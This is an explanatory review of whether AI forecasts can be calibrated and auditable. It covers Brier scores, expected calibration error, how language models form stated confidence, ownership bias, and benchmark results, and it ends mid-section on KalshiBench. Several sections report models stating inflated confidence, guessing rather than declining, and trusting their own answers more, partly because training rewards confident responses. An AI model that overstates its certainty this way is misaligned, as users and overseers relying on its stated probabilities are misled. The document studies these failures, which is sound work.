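# Can explicit confidence levels and justification records make AI forecasts calibrated and auditable?

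## Forecasts, stated confidence, and how calibration is scored

AI forecasting uses artificial intelligence, today mostly large language models, to estimate how likely future events are. A large language model is a program that learns from text to predict what comes next. Asked for a forecast, it might write that a central bank has a 70% chance of cutting its rate by September, then give a few paragraphs of reasons. The events to which the model gives 70% might happen only half the time, and its reasons may not help someone looking for a mistake. Fixing one of these problems does little for the other. A weather service can issue excellent rain probabilities from a simulation that no one can follow, and an analyst can document every step of reaching a probability that is far too high.

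### Questions with a definite answer

A forecast as vague as "economic trouble in Britain" cannot be scored. Scoring requires resolution, the moment when a question gets its true answer under rules fixed in advance. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) presents FABench, a test of AI forecasters. Each question pairs a yes-or-no statement with a rule naming the source that decides the outcome. One question, dated July 1, 2026, is whether the first estimate of UK GDP growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics release of August 13 determines the answer. The words "first estimate" matter because statistical offices revise their figures, so growth could be above 0.6% in one release and below it in the next.

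The quarter was already over by July 1, but nobody had published the figure, so the forecast was still a real one. A test on past events can likewise be a real forecast if the model has no access to the outcome. Researchers use such tests because waiting for future events is slow. The danger is leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model through its training data or through a web page that someone has since updated.

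A language model can forecast directly from what it learned in training, or it can work as an agent that searches for information before giving a probability. Wang and colleagues ran models both ways, without tools and with up to 100 searches and page reads per question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes how such an agent works. At each step, the model reads the history so far, rewrites a short summary of its beliefs, and chooses its next action, such as a web search or a look-up in a financial database. It submits a probability after at most ten steps. Other people can then inspect the agent's queries and the pages it read, whereas a direct answer leaves them only its own text.

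Either way, the number is written text, which researchers call stated or verbalized confidence. It differs from token probability, which is the probability of an answer's words under the model's output distribution. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, treats the two as separate measurements and warns that a printed "70%" may reflect rounding or instruction-following habits.

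### The probability of an event and the confidence behind it

"Confidence" can also mean how well supported an estimate is, and this second meaning causes confusion. A person might assign a 50% probability both to heads on a fair coin and to a win in a lawsuit in an unfamiliar country. An hour of reading could change the lawsuit estimate substantially but wouldn't change the coin estimate.

US intelligence agencies have tried for decades to keep likelihood separate from confidence. Their current rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually cited as ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. Analysts must state how likely an event is and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. Their confidence depends on the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their understanding of the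 topic. Likelihood has seven verbal bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) through "likely" (55–80%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). To prevent confusion, the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

The National Intelligence University found that, despite the rule, agencies still disagreed about what a confidence level is based on and most reports seemed to default to "moderate" (NIU (2024), finished in 2019 and later released by ODNI). In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency had tried using percentages for the judgment and letters for the source material, but it dropped the system. NIU also points out that probability and confidence constrain each other. "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" can reasonably have moderate confidence, but "almost certainly" with low confidence makes no sense, because a probability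 near 100% already presupposes strong evidence.

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out a parallel system for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. From these ratings they derive a confidence level on a five-step scale, which readers are not to interpret as a probability. Likelihood has its own scale, on which "likely" covers 66–100%, so the word means something different in a climate report and an intelligence report. Authors must not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know. This rule is especially relevant to machine forecasts, because a model's output of 50% may reflect either even odds or a lack of knowledge.

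The climate guidance also calls for a "traceable account", a description in the text of the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement. Where relevant, the account includes the assumptions and how authors reconciled conflicting lines of evidence. The request came from an outside review, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017). *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three later IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

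Part of the difficulty is that outcomes can test a probability but can't directly test a confidence level. If analysts make enough 70% forecasts, evaluators can count how often the predicted events happened, but "moderate confidence" doesn't correspond to any frequency. At most, evaluators can check whether high-confidence estimates move less than low-confidence ones when new evidence comes in. Murphy's agent stores a probability, a confidence level, the evidence on each side and a list of open questions, but only the probability is scored.

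### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an AI forecaster estimates the probability of 100 events. It gives 50 of them a 90% chance, and 40 happen. It gives the other 50 a 20% chance, and 10 happen.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The forecasts at 20% are perfectly calibrated, since 10 of 50 came true. Those at 90% are overconfident by ten points, since only 80% came true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. It is considerable here, because events in the 90% group happened four times as often as events in the 20% group. That ratio would be the same if the forecaster had given the two groups probabilities of 60% and 50%, respectively.

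In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) proposes a broader definition, under which predictions are calibrated for a set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. The 100 forecasts add up to 55 (45 from the 90% group and 10 from the 20% group), but 50 events occurred. Whether forecasts are calibrated in this sense depends on the set chosen. If 15 of the events at 20% had happened instead of 10, the totals for the full set would match, even though each group's forecasts would be off by ten percentage points. Forecasts calibrated this way give the number of events that will occur but don't identify which ones. Höltgen argues that this is enough for good decisions when the forecasts are calibrated on sets of events with equal stakes.

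Overconfident forecasts can lose money even when the forecaster's discrimination is good. Suppose someone bets on each of 50 forecasts made at 90% confidence, winning £1 if the event happens and losing £5 if it does not. If 45 of the events happen, as the forecasts imply, the bets make £20 in total. If only 40 happen, the bets lose £10.

Calibration can also improve without a matching gain in the ability to tell cases apart. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells were cancerous, before and after seeing the output of a classifier that was right 94% of the time. Among participants who saw the classifier's original, rather cautious probabilities, calibration error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041 on the reliability measure explained below. Their ability to tell the cells apart did not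 improve credibly more than that of participants who saw other displays. Much of what they learned seems to have been to give less extreme probabilities in general.

### The Brier score and its parts

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

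Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 1. In the example, each 90% forecast adds 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while each 20% forecast adds 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not. The sum is 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 10 × 0.64 + 40 × 0.04 = 16.5, and dividing by the 100 forecasts gives a score of 0.165.

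That single number mixes calibration with discrimination. Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 how to separate them:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

"Reliability" here measures error, so a low value is good, and "resolution" has nothing to do with a question resolving. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) gives a compact derivation, which can be applied to the example. If a fraction f of the forecasts with the same stated probability p came true, their mean squared error is f(1 − f) + (p − f)². The f(1 − f) part is scatter that no single probability for the group could remove, and it is 0.16 in both groups. The (p − f)² part is miscalibration, which is 0.01 for the 90% group and zero for the 20% group. The average of these two values, 0.005, is the reliability term.

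The scatter of 0.16 is itself the difference between two terms. The base rate b is the frequency of the event over the whole set, here 50 in 100. For someone who knew only the base rate, the variance would be b(1 − b) = 0.25. This is the uncertainty term, and it depends only on the questions. Sorting the questions produces two groups, with frequencies of 80% and 20%. Each frequency is 30 points from the base rate, so the sorting removes 0.3² = 0.09 of that variance. This is the resolution term, which measures discrimination. The full score is therefore 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.165.

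*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that a forecast beats the base rate only if its resolution term is larger than its reliability term. The forecaster in the example easily meets this condition. The arithmetic is simple because there are only two stated probabilities. Dozens of different values would have to be grouped, and the grouping affects the result. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) observes that after half a century researchers agree on what the components mean but still dispute their exact form.

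### Expected calibration error and the Brier Index

Much of the machine learning literature reports calibration alone, as the expected calibration error (ECE). Wang and colleagues use the common version. They sort forecasts into ten bins of equal width, take the absolute gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the fraction of events that happened, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its number of forecasts:

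ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |p̄_k − f_k|

Here n_k is the number of forecasts in bin k, p̄_k is their average probability, and f_k is the fraction that came true. In the example, p̄_k and f_k differ by 0.10 for half the forecasts and are equal for the rest, so the ECE is 0.05.

The Brier Index is a rescaling of the Brier score for readers who find squared probabilities opaque. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced it for ForecastBench, a public comparison of human and AI forecasters:

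Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster has a Brier Index of 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. The example scores about 59.4, the same as a hypothetical forecaster who says 59.4% for everything that happens and 40.6% for everything that does not. A forecaster who says 51% before every event that happens and 49% before every event that does not is on the right side of 50% every time but scores 51, so the index is not the percentage of correct answers, though it is easy to misread it that way.

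The table applies these measures to the example and to three other imaginary forecasters, each facing 100 questions of which half resolve to yes.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Resolution term | Reliability term | ECE | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example: 90% and 20% | 0.165 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 59.4 |
| The example with 90% lowered to 80% | 0.160 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 60.0 |
| Always 50%, the base rate | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
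| Only 100% or 0%, right nine times in ten | 0.100 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 68.4 |

A forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but useless. If the base rate is 50%, half the events do happen, but the forecasts contain no information about which half. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) states more generally that a constant base-rate forecast is the only fully reliable forecast with no discrimination. A low ECE alone therefore doesn't show that a forecaster is useful.

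The forecaster who says only 100% or 0% has the opposite profile, with the best Brier score in the table and the worst calibration. Wang and colleagues report ECE alongside the Brier Index because strong discrimination can hide overconfidence in the overall score, and people who weigh the chance of an event against what they would lose if it happened need the stated probability to be correct. Lowering 90% to 80% is a simple case of recalibration, which adjusts new forecasts using a rule fitted to past forecasts and their outcomes. It removes the miscalibration completely but changes the Brier score by only 0.005, so someone looking only at that score would hardly notice an error that would have lost money on the bets above.

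Average scores also depend on the mix of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. Stating the base rate earns 0.25 on the coin flips and 0.0475 on the rare events. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but states the base rate on the coin flips averages 0.125. One who states the base rate on the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin flips averages about 0.10, and looks clearly better. Plain accuracy is an even worse measure. If there is one question for each of 100 cardinals about whether he will become Pope, answering no to all of them is right 99 times out of 100.

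For such reasons, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The logarithmic score penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99% instead of 90% raises the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6.

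### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can do no better, on average, than to report the probability it believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse on average (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). The Brier score, where lower is better, is strictly proper. If the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest only when p = q. For example, when q is 80%, the expected score is 0.16 for a report of 80%, 0.17 for 90%, and 0.20 for 100%.

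The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score, though it seems just as natural. If the true probability is 80%, reporting 80% gives an expected absolute error of 0.32, while reporting 100% gives 0.20, so forecasters score better by exaggerating. ECE is not strictly proper either, because a forecaster who knows much more than the base rate can ignore that knowledge, report the base rate every time, and still score a perfect zero.

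The Brier Index has a mild form of the same defect. Kučinskas and colleagues first described it as strictly proper, then corrected themselves in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, the index is 100 × (1 − |p − y|), which falls linearly as absolute error grows. The distortion shrinks as the number of questions increases. In their example of ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best report is very close to 70%. ForecastBench rankings were unaffected because the index transforms scores only after averaging them. The correction matters more for anyone who wants to train a model on the index one question at a time.

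### How many resolved questions it takes

The 90% forecasts in the example came true 80% of the time, which could be bad luck. If 90% were the right probability, the share of 50 events that happen would vary between sets of questions with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), about 4.2 percentage points. The ten-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors, and 40 or fewer events would happen in roughly one set out of forty. Overconfidence is the better explanation, though far from certain.

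Detecting smaller gaps takes many more questions, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. A five-point gap at a stated 90% equals two standard errors with 144 resolved forecasts, and matching the example's 2.4 standard errors takes 200. But with 144 forecasts, a forecaster whose true rate is 85% would show a gap that large only about half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes about 315. At a stated 50%, where outcomes vary most, a five-point gap equals two standard errors only with 400 forecasts. These counts are for a single stated probability, and checking ten bins across the whole scale to the same two-standard-error threshold takes about 2,700. For human judges, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* states that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more trials.

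Small samples distort ECE most, because it adds up the absolute gaps across bins, so chance deviations in opposite directions don't cancel. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 50 forecasts at 90% and 50 at 20% would have an average ECE of about 0.04 from chance alone, close to the 0.05 in the example. FABench's 287 questions, spread evenly over ten bins, would give a perfectly calibrated forecaster an ECE of roughly 0.06. These figures assume independent questions, and Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledge that many forecasting questions are not independent. Twenty questions about one election, for example, provide much less evidence than twenty independent questions.

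### Two meanings of "auditable"

These scores describe many forecasts together. To examine a single forecast, a reader needs its justification record, which stores the question, time, evidence, assumptions, reasons, probability and any later revisions. People use "auditable" in two senses to describe a forecast with such a record.

A forecast is sometimes called auditable when someone else can reconstruct it from its record. To support this, ICD 203 requires analysts to identify their sources, distinguish assumptions from reported information, and explain how a judgment differs from the one they published before. FABench automatically logs every step of an agent's research with time-stamped evidence.

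The more demanding meaning is that a reader of the record can find the forecast's errors. Wang and colleagues managed this in some cases, tracing bad forecasts to agents that preferred unofficial reports over newer official statements. But a log can be complete and still defeat its readers, through sheer length if nothing else. The written reasons may also be the wrong place to look. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text a model produces before its answer, and a rationale is any explanation offered in support of a forecast, whether or not it produced the forecast. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasons are the ones that determined the output. If it is low, an auditor, meaning a person or program that checks a forecast or its record for errors, can approve every sentence and miss the cause of the mistake. (Dixon uses "auditable" differently again, for a probability estimate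 that has passed validation on cases held back for the purpose. That is much closer to calibration.)

Outcomes are a poor guide to whether an auditor has succeeded. In the example, ten of the 50 forecasts made at 90% confidence failed. About five would be expected to fail even with perfect calibration, and the outcomes don't show which failures were bad luck. Some of the 40 successes may have rested on bad reasoning that happened not to matter. An auditor who flagged all ten failures would probably raise several false alarms (reports of errors that don't exist) and might miss real errors among the successes. Measuring an auditor's performance therefore requires forecasts whose errors someone has established independently of the outcomes.

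## How a language model arrives at a stated confidence

Researchers commonly get a confidence figure from a language model in one of four ways. They ask the model to state one, read the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, sample several answers and count how many agree, or estimate it from the network's internal activity. They mostly test these methods on trivia and exam questions, because a program can grade thousands of them at once. In these tests, "confidence" means the probability that the model's own answer is correct, which differs slightly from a forecaster's probability that an event will happen.

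### Words, tokens, samples and activations

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) introduced this method under the name "verbalized probability". Given a subtraction problem, for example, the model writes its answer and then "61%" or "medium confidence". This works on any model that produces text, including the many commercial models whose developers don't release token probabilities. The form of the request affects calibration, though. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes experiments in which models had to assign probabilities summing to 1 across several candidate answers. Calibration improved on several sets of questions, but got worse for a small model on olympiad-level problems.

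A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over all possible tokens. Suppose that after a yes-or-no question the model gives "Yes" 42% and "No" 18%, with the rest going to other openings. Rescaling these two token probabilities to sum to 100% gives 70% for yes. A longer answer can be scored by the product of its token probabilities or by their geometric mean, which doesn't penalize length. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71. Neither score is the probability that the answer is true, because a model might split its probability between "Paris" and "the city of Paris", which lowers the score of each without making either less correct. A variant called P(True) avoids this by showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it is true,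 and reading the probability of the token "true".

Token probabilities also become hard to interpret when a model reasons before answering. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but found that the reasoning distorted the token probabilities. Once the model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token C is almost certain to follow, even if the argument was weak.

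Sampling means putting the same question to the model repeatedly, with some randomness in its output. If eight of ten answers agree, the confidence is 80%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual mathematical starting point, the predictive entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y. Entropy is zero when every sample gives the same answer and rises as the answers vary more. It measures consistency, so a model that repeats the same misconception in all ten samples appears certain.

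The fourth method, probing, uses activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Researchers record the activations for many graded questions and fit a simple regression that uses them to predict whether the model's answer will be correct. This requires access to the model's internals. A successful probe also shows only that the activations contain information about correctness, which the model may not use.

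### What a stated number draws on

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence just reports its token probabilities, in which case the two would agree closely. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, on trivia questions. In one experiment, they copied the activations at the line break just after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the same place after a different, high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, even though the text of the second question and answer had not changed. The same kind of intervention one token later had no such effect.

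The request for a confidence rating comes after that line break, and the network can't use later text. The model therefore evaluates its answer as it finishes writing it, stores the result, and retrieves it when the request arrives. Blocking this retrieval changed the stated number in about 21% of cases. Blocking the model from referring back to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than in a control.

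Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Token-probability scores and stated confidence therefore disagree largely because they draw on different information. Stated confidence was still related to accuracy, since a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher value than a wrong one 71% of the time. Most of these experiments suppressed written reasoning, but a smaller set on a reasoning model, Magistral Small, found the stored evaluation in the same place.

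*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16–0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03–0.11 for a token-based score. These figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers had recalibrated only the token-based score. When they also recalibrated stated confidence, its ECE fell to 0.005–0.032.

### The same answer in a different context

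Published comparisons disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was, while Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that token probability did better on less common questions. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) finds the two about equal in English on a multiple-choice knowledge test, but in African languages stated confidence is worse, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561 compared with 0.429 for token probability.

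Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that some of the disagreement comes from the measurement. They asked five open models for short answers to questions from four datasets, along with a probability that each answer was correct. They then kept the answer, the stated probability and the grade fixed, and recomputed only the token score with different text before the answer. One version used only the question, and another used the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability.

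Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the ECEs of the two scores differed by 0.304 on average when the token score came from the bare question. Switching to the original prompt changed this gap by 0.287, almost as much as the gap itself, and changed which score was better calibrated in eight of the 20 combinations. The average token score for the same answers rose from 0.149 to 0.732, going from mostly too low to always too high. The errors in the two directions were about equally large, so the token score's average ECE barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, despite this shift.

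The context also affected discrimination, the chance that a correct answer got a higher token score than a wrong one. This rose from 57% with the bare question to 76% with the original prompt, compared with 70% for stated confidence. Most of the change came from the instruction, and asking for a short guess without mentioning confidence had much of the effect. When the models instead chose a letter from a list of options, the ECE gap shifted by at most 0.057 for four of the five models. A yes-or-no forecast is closer to that format than to open trivia, so its token probabilities may be less sensitive to context than the main result suggests.

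Kim and Kang also gave the models ready-made answers to rate. The models stated only 0.056 more confidence in a correct answer than in a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs they stated less in the correct one. Replacing one correct name with another for the same thing could have a larger effect, changing confidence by 0.114 on average.

### Training, chat templates and ownership

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. This rewards accurate token probabilities because the training penalty is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. Developers then train the resulting base model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, and neither goal requires calibration.

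Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the loss of calibration in six open-weight models, using token probabilities on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The average ECE was about 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 after the later training, although accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points. Adding the chat template, the fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model, raised ECE to 0.22, so the later training accounted for more than four-fifths of the total increase. One explanation from earlier work is that reward models, the programs that score responses to guide this training, give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are correct.

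The chat template also affects how models rate answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, then asked for a confidence rating. Models gave higher ratings to answers in their own turn, which the researchers call an "ownership bias". When the model chose from seven labels ranging from "very low" to "very high", moving the answer to the user's message lowered confidence by an average of 27 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 26. With numerical percentages, both fell by 18 points. With P(True), ECE fell by 10 points.

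The design of this experiment probably makes the remedy look more effective than it is. The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn as the model's "own" answer, rather than letting the model choose. Three-quarters of the answers were therefore wrong, and anything that lowers confidence across the board improves calibration on such a set. The prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" in one, "the answer" in the other). Moving the answer to the user's turn still left the ratings too high. Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence across them should sum to 100%, but it summed to 198–315% in the model's turn and 135–243% in the user's, depending on the method.

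The effect also appeared on open-ended questions, where answers in the model's turn had average ECEs 6 to 18 points higher. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed differences of 8 to 11 points on MMLU. Kim and Kang found a related tendency when models weren't told who wrote each answer. On questions a model had got wrong, it was slightly more confident in its own wrong answer than in another model's. They suggest that this may be because the model agrees with its answer, not because it wrote it. But agreement can't explain the ownership effect, because the answer is identical in both conditions.

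### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that models contain the information needed for well-calibrated confidence statements but fail to use it when they state a number. They studied three base models with 7–8 billion parameters, using one prompt that asked only for an answer and another that asked only for a confidence rating. A linear probe on activations from the answer prompt predicted how often the model would answer a given question correctly over 50 attempts. In their illustrated example, the probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. A second probe, trained on activations from the confidence prompt, predicted the confidence the model would state.

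Each probe defines a direction, which is a particular weighting of the activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Comparing ten directions for each quantity instead of one gave a similar result, with the two sets about as far apart as random sets.

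The relationship got worse when a single prompt combined requests for a rating and a solution. By a different measure, which compares average activations between high and low cases, similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it had to do both. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". The name may be misleading, because the combined request alone seems to be enough to cause the effect. The request for a rating comes first, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning.

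The confidence direction also influences the output. Adding it to the activations raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. Using the accuracy probe to set the adjustment for each question cut ECE on a set of mathematics problems from 15–36 percentage points to 3–11. The finding may not hold for larger models, which the study did not test. Stated confidence can still be informative when the directions are unrelated, since in the much larger Gemma model it separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well.

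### LifeEval and the effect of difficulty

Many models hardly vary the confidence they state, so it can't follow changes in difficulty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3–9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three small reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses.

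Michael and colleagues examined the effect of question difficulty by testing 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The study was preregistered, meaning that they published their analysis plan in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on law-school logic puzzles, where accuracy was 58.6%, but nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

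These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built a new one, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and the age that they have already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the correct probability. If q_i is the chance that a person who reaches age i dies at that age, then for someone alive at age a, a guess of k with a margin of r years is right with probability

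P = Σ S_i q_i, summed from i = k − r to k + r, where S_i = (1 − q_a)(1 − q_(a+1)) … (1 − q_(i−1))

S_i is the chance of surviving from age a to age i. Scoring against P rather than individual deaths removes the effect of luck on single outcomes. The researchers disclose that this departed from their preregistered plan.

With a margin of one year, models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise without any bias toward high confidence. For example, if confidence moves only half as far from 50% as accuracy does, it will be 30% when accuracy is 10%, and 70% when accuracy is 90%. Whether a model looks overconfident overall therefore depends partly on how many hard questions the test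 contains.

| LifeEval result | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Stated values that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The reasoning models guessed ages about as well as the chat models but were far better calibrated. Most of the hard-easy effect came from the chat models. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the life tables may have been in the training data. A model that can recall or approximate them has an advantage it wouldn't have on most questions about the future.

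### Guessing is different from stating a confidence

For the leading models of late 2026, the closest available measurement is how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge for the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics that a model could answer or decline. In October 2026 the firm replaced it with a 3,000-question version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

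The lowest rate on the new version is 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons, and it alone can make a large difference, since Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort. At maximum effort, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor.

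A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as the firm's description implies, about 12% of its responses are wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, so the most accurate model is not the one that guesses least.

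The hallucination rate also doesn't measure calibration, because it depends on whether the model chooses to answer, not on the probability it assigns. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, a perfectly calibrated model with a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions should answer them all. It will get about 40 wrong and decline none, for a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that declines unless it is nearly certain will have a low rate even if every percentage it states is badly off. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* finds that stated and token-based confidence each help predict when a model will decline, but the hallucination rate also depends on how cautious a developer has made the model.

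### Known answers and future events

*Position* (2026) treats calibration as a model's prediction of its own performance. For a question with a known answer, it checks confidence directly by comparing the stated probability with the model's accuracy over repeated attempts at the question. If 14 of 20 attempts are correct, the model should state 70% confidence. There is no equivalent check for a forecast of a central bank's decision in September, because the bank decides only once. If the model made 20 identical forecasts, they would show only that it is consistent.

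Uncertainty about a forecast also has a different source from uncertainty about a known fact. When a model is unsure of a capital city, the answer is probably in its training data, and a probe can detect from the model's activations how well it has retained that fact. A future election result is not in any training data. A probe fitted on trivia may respond to how familiar a subject is, but familiar subjects are not necessarily predictable. A model trained on a century of football reports may still predict the winner of the next final poorly.

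Complete knowledge of a fact also justifies 100% confidence, but the best possible forecast of an event may be 60%. A habit of stating 95% is mostly harmless on easy trivia but would be a serious error in such a forecast. The problem can get worse when a prompt asks for yes or no and then for confidence in that answer, because the model commits to an answer before rating it, which is when the ownership effect occurs. In this format, 90% confidence in "no" means a 10% probability of the event. Asking for that probability directly avoids the initial commitment.

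A model's calibration on one kind of question can reveal little about its calibration on another. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6,000 knowledge and common-sense questions. It stated 99.5% confidence on average but was right 80.9% of the time, and its confidence had almost no correlation with its accuracy. Their grading may be unreliable, since another model scored 6.6% on a four-choice test, far below chance, but a grading fault wouldn't affect the stated confidence. On LifeEval, the same model stated 53.4% confidence on average against a true probability of 53.8%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.025.

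LifeEval is closer to forecasting than trivia is, because even the best guess is right only 56.8% of the time on average. But its questions concern large populations with stable death rates. Elections and ceasefires have no equivalent of a mortality table, so the forecaster has to decide which past events are similar enough to supply a base rate.

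## How well calibrated AI forecasts of real events are

Several groups have collected language models' forecasts of real events and scored them against the outcomes. Some publish calibration results, while others publish only an overall score or a ranking.

### KalshiBench and an ambiguous number

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) presents KalshiBench, a test built from questions on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Five models answered 300 questions that closed in October or November 2025, given only each question and its resolution rules. Forty percent of the events happened, so always forecasting 40% would have given a Brier score of 0.24. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better, at 0.227. The other four scored between 0.339 and 0.433, worse than always forecasting 50%. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from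 0.120 for Claude to 0.395 for GPT-5.2.

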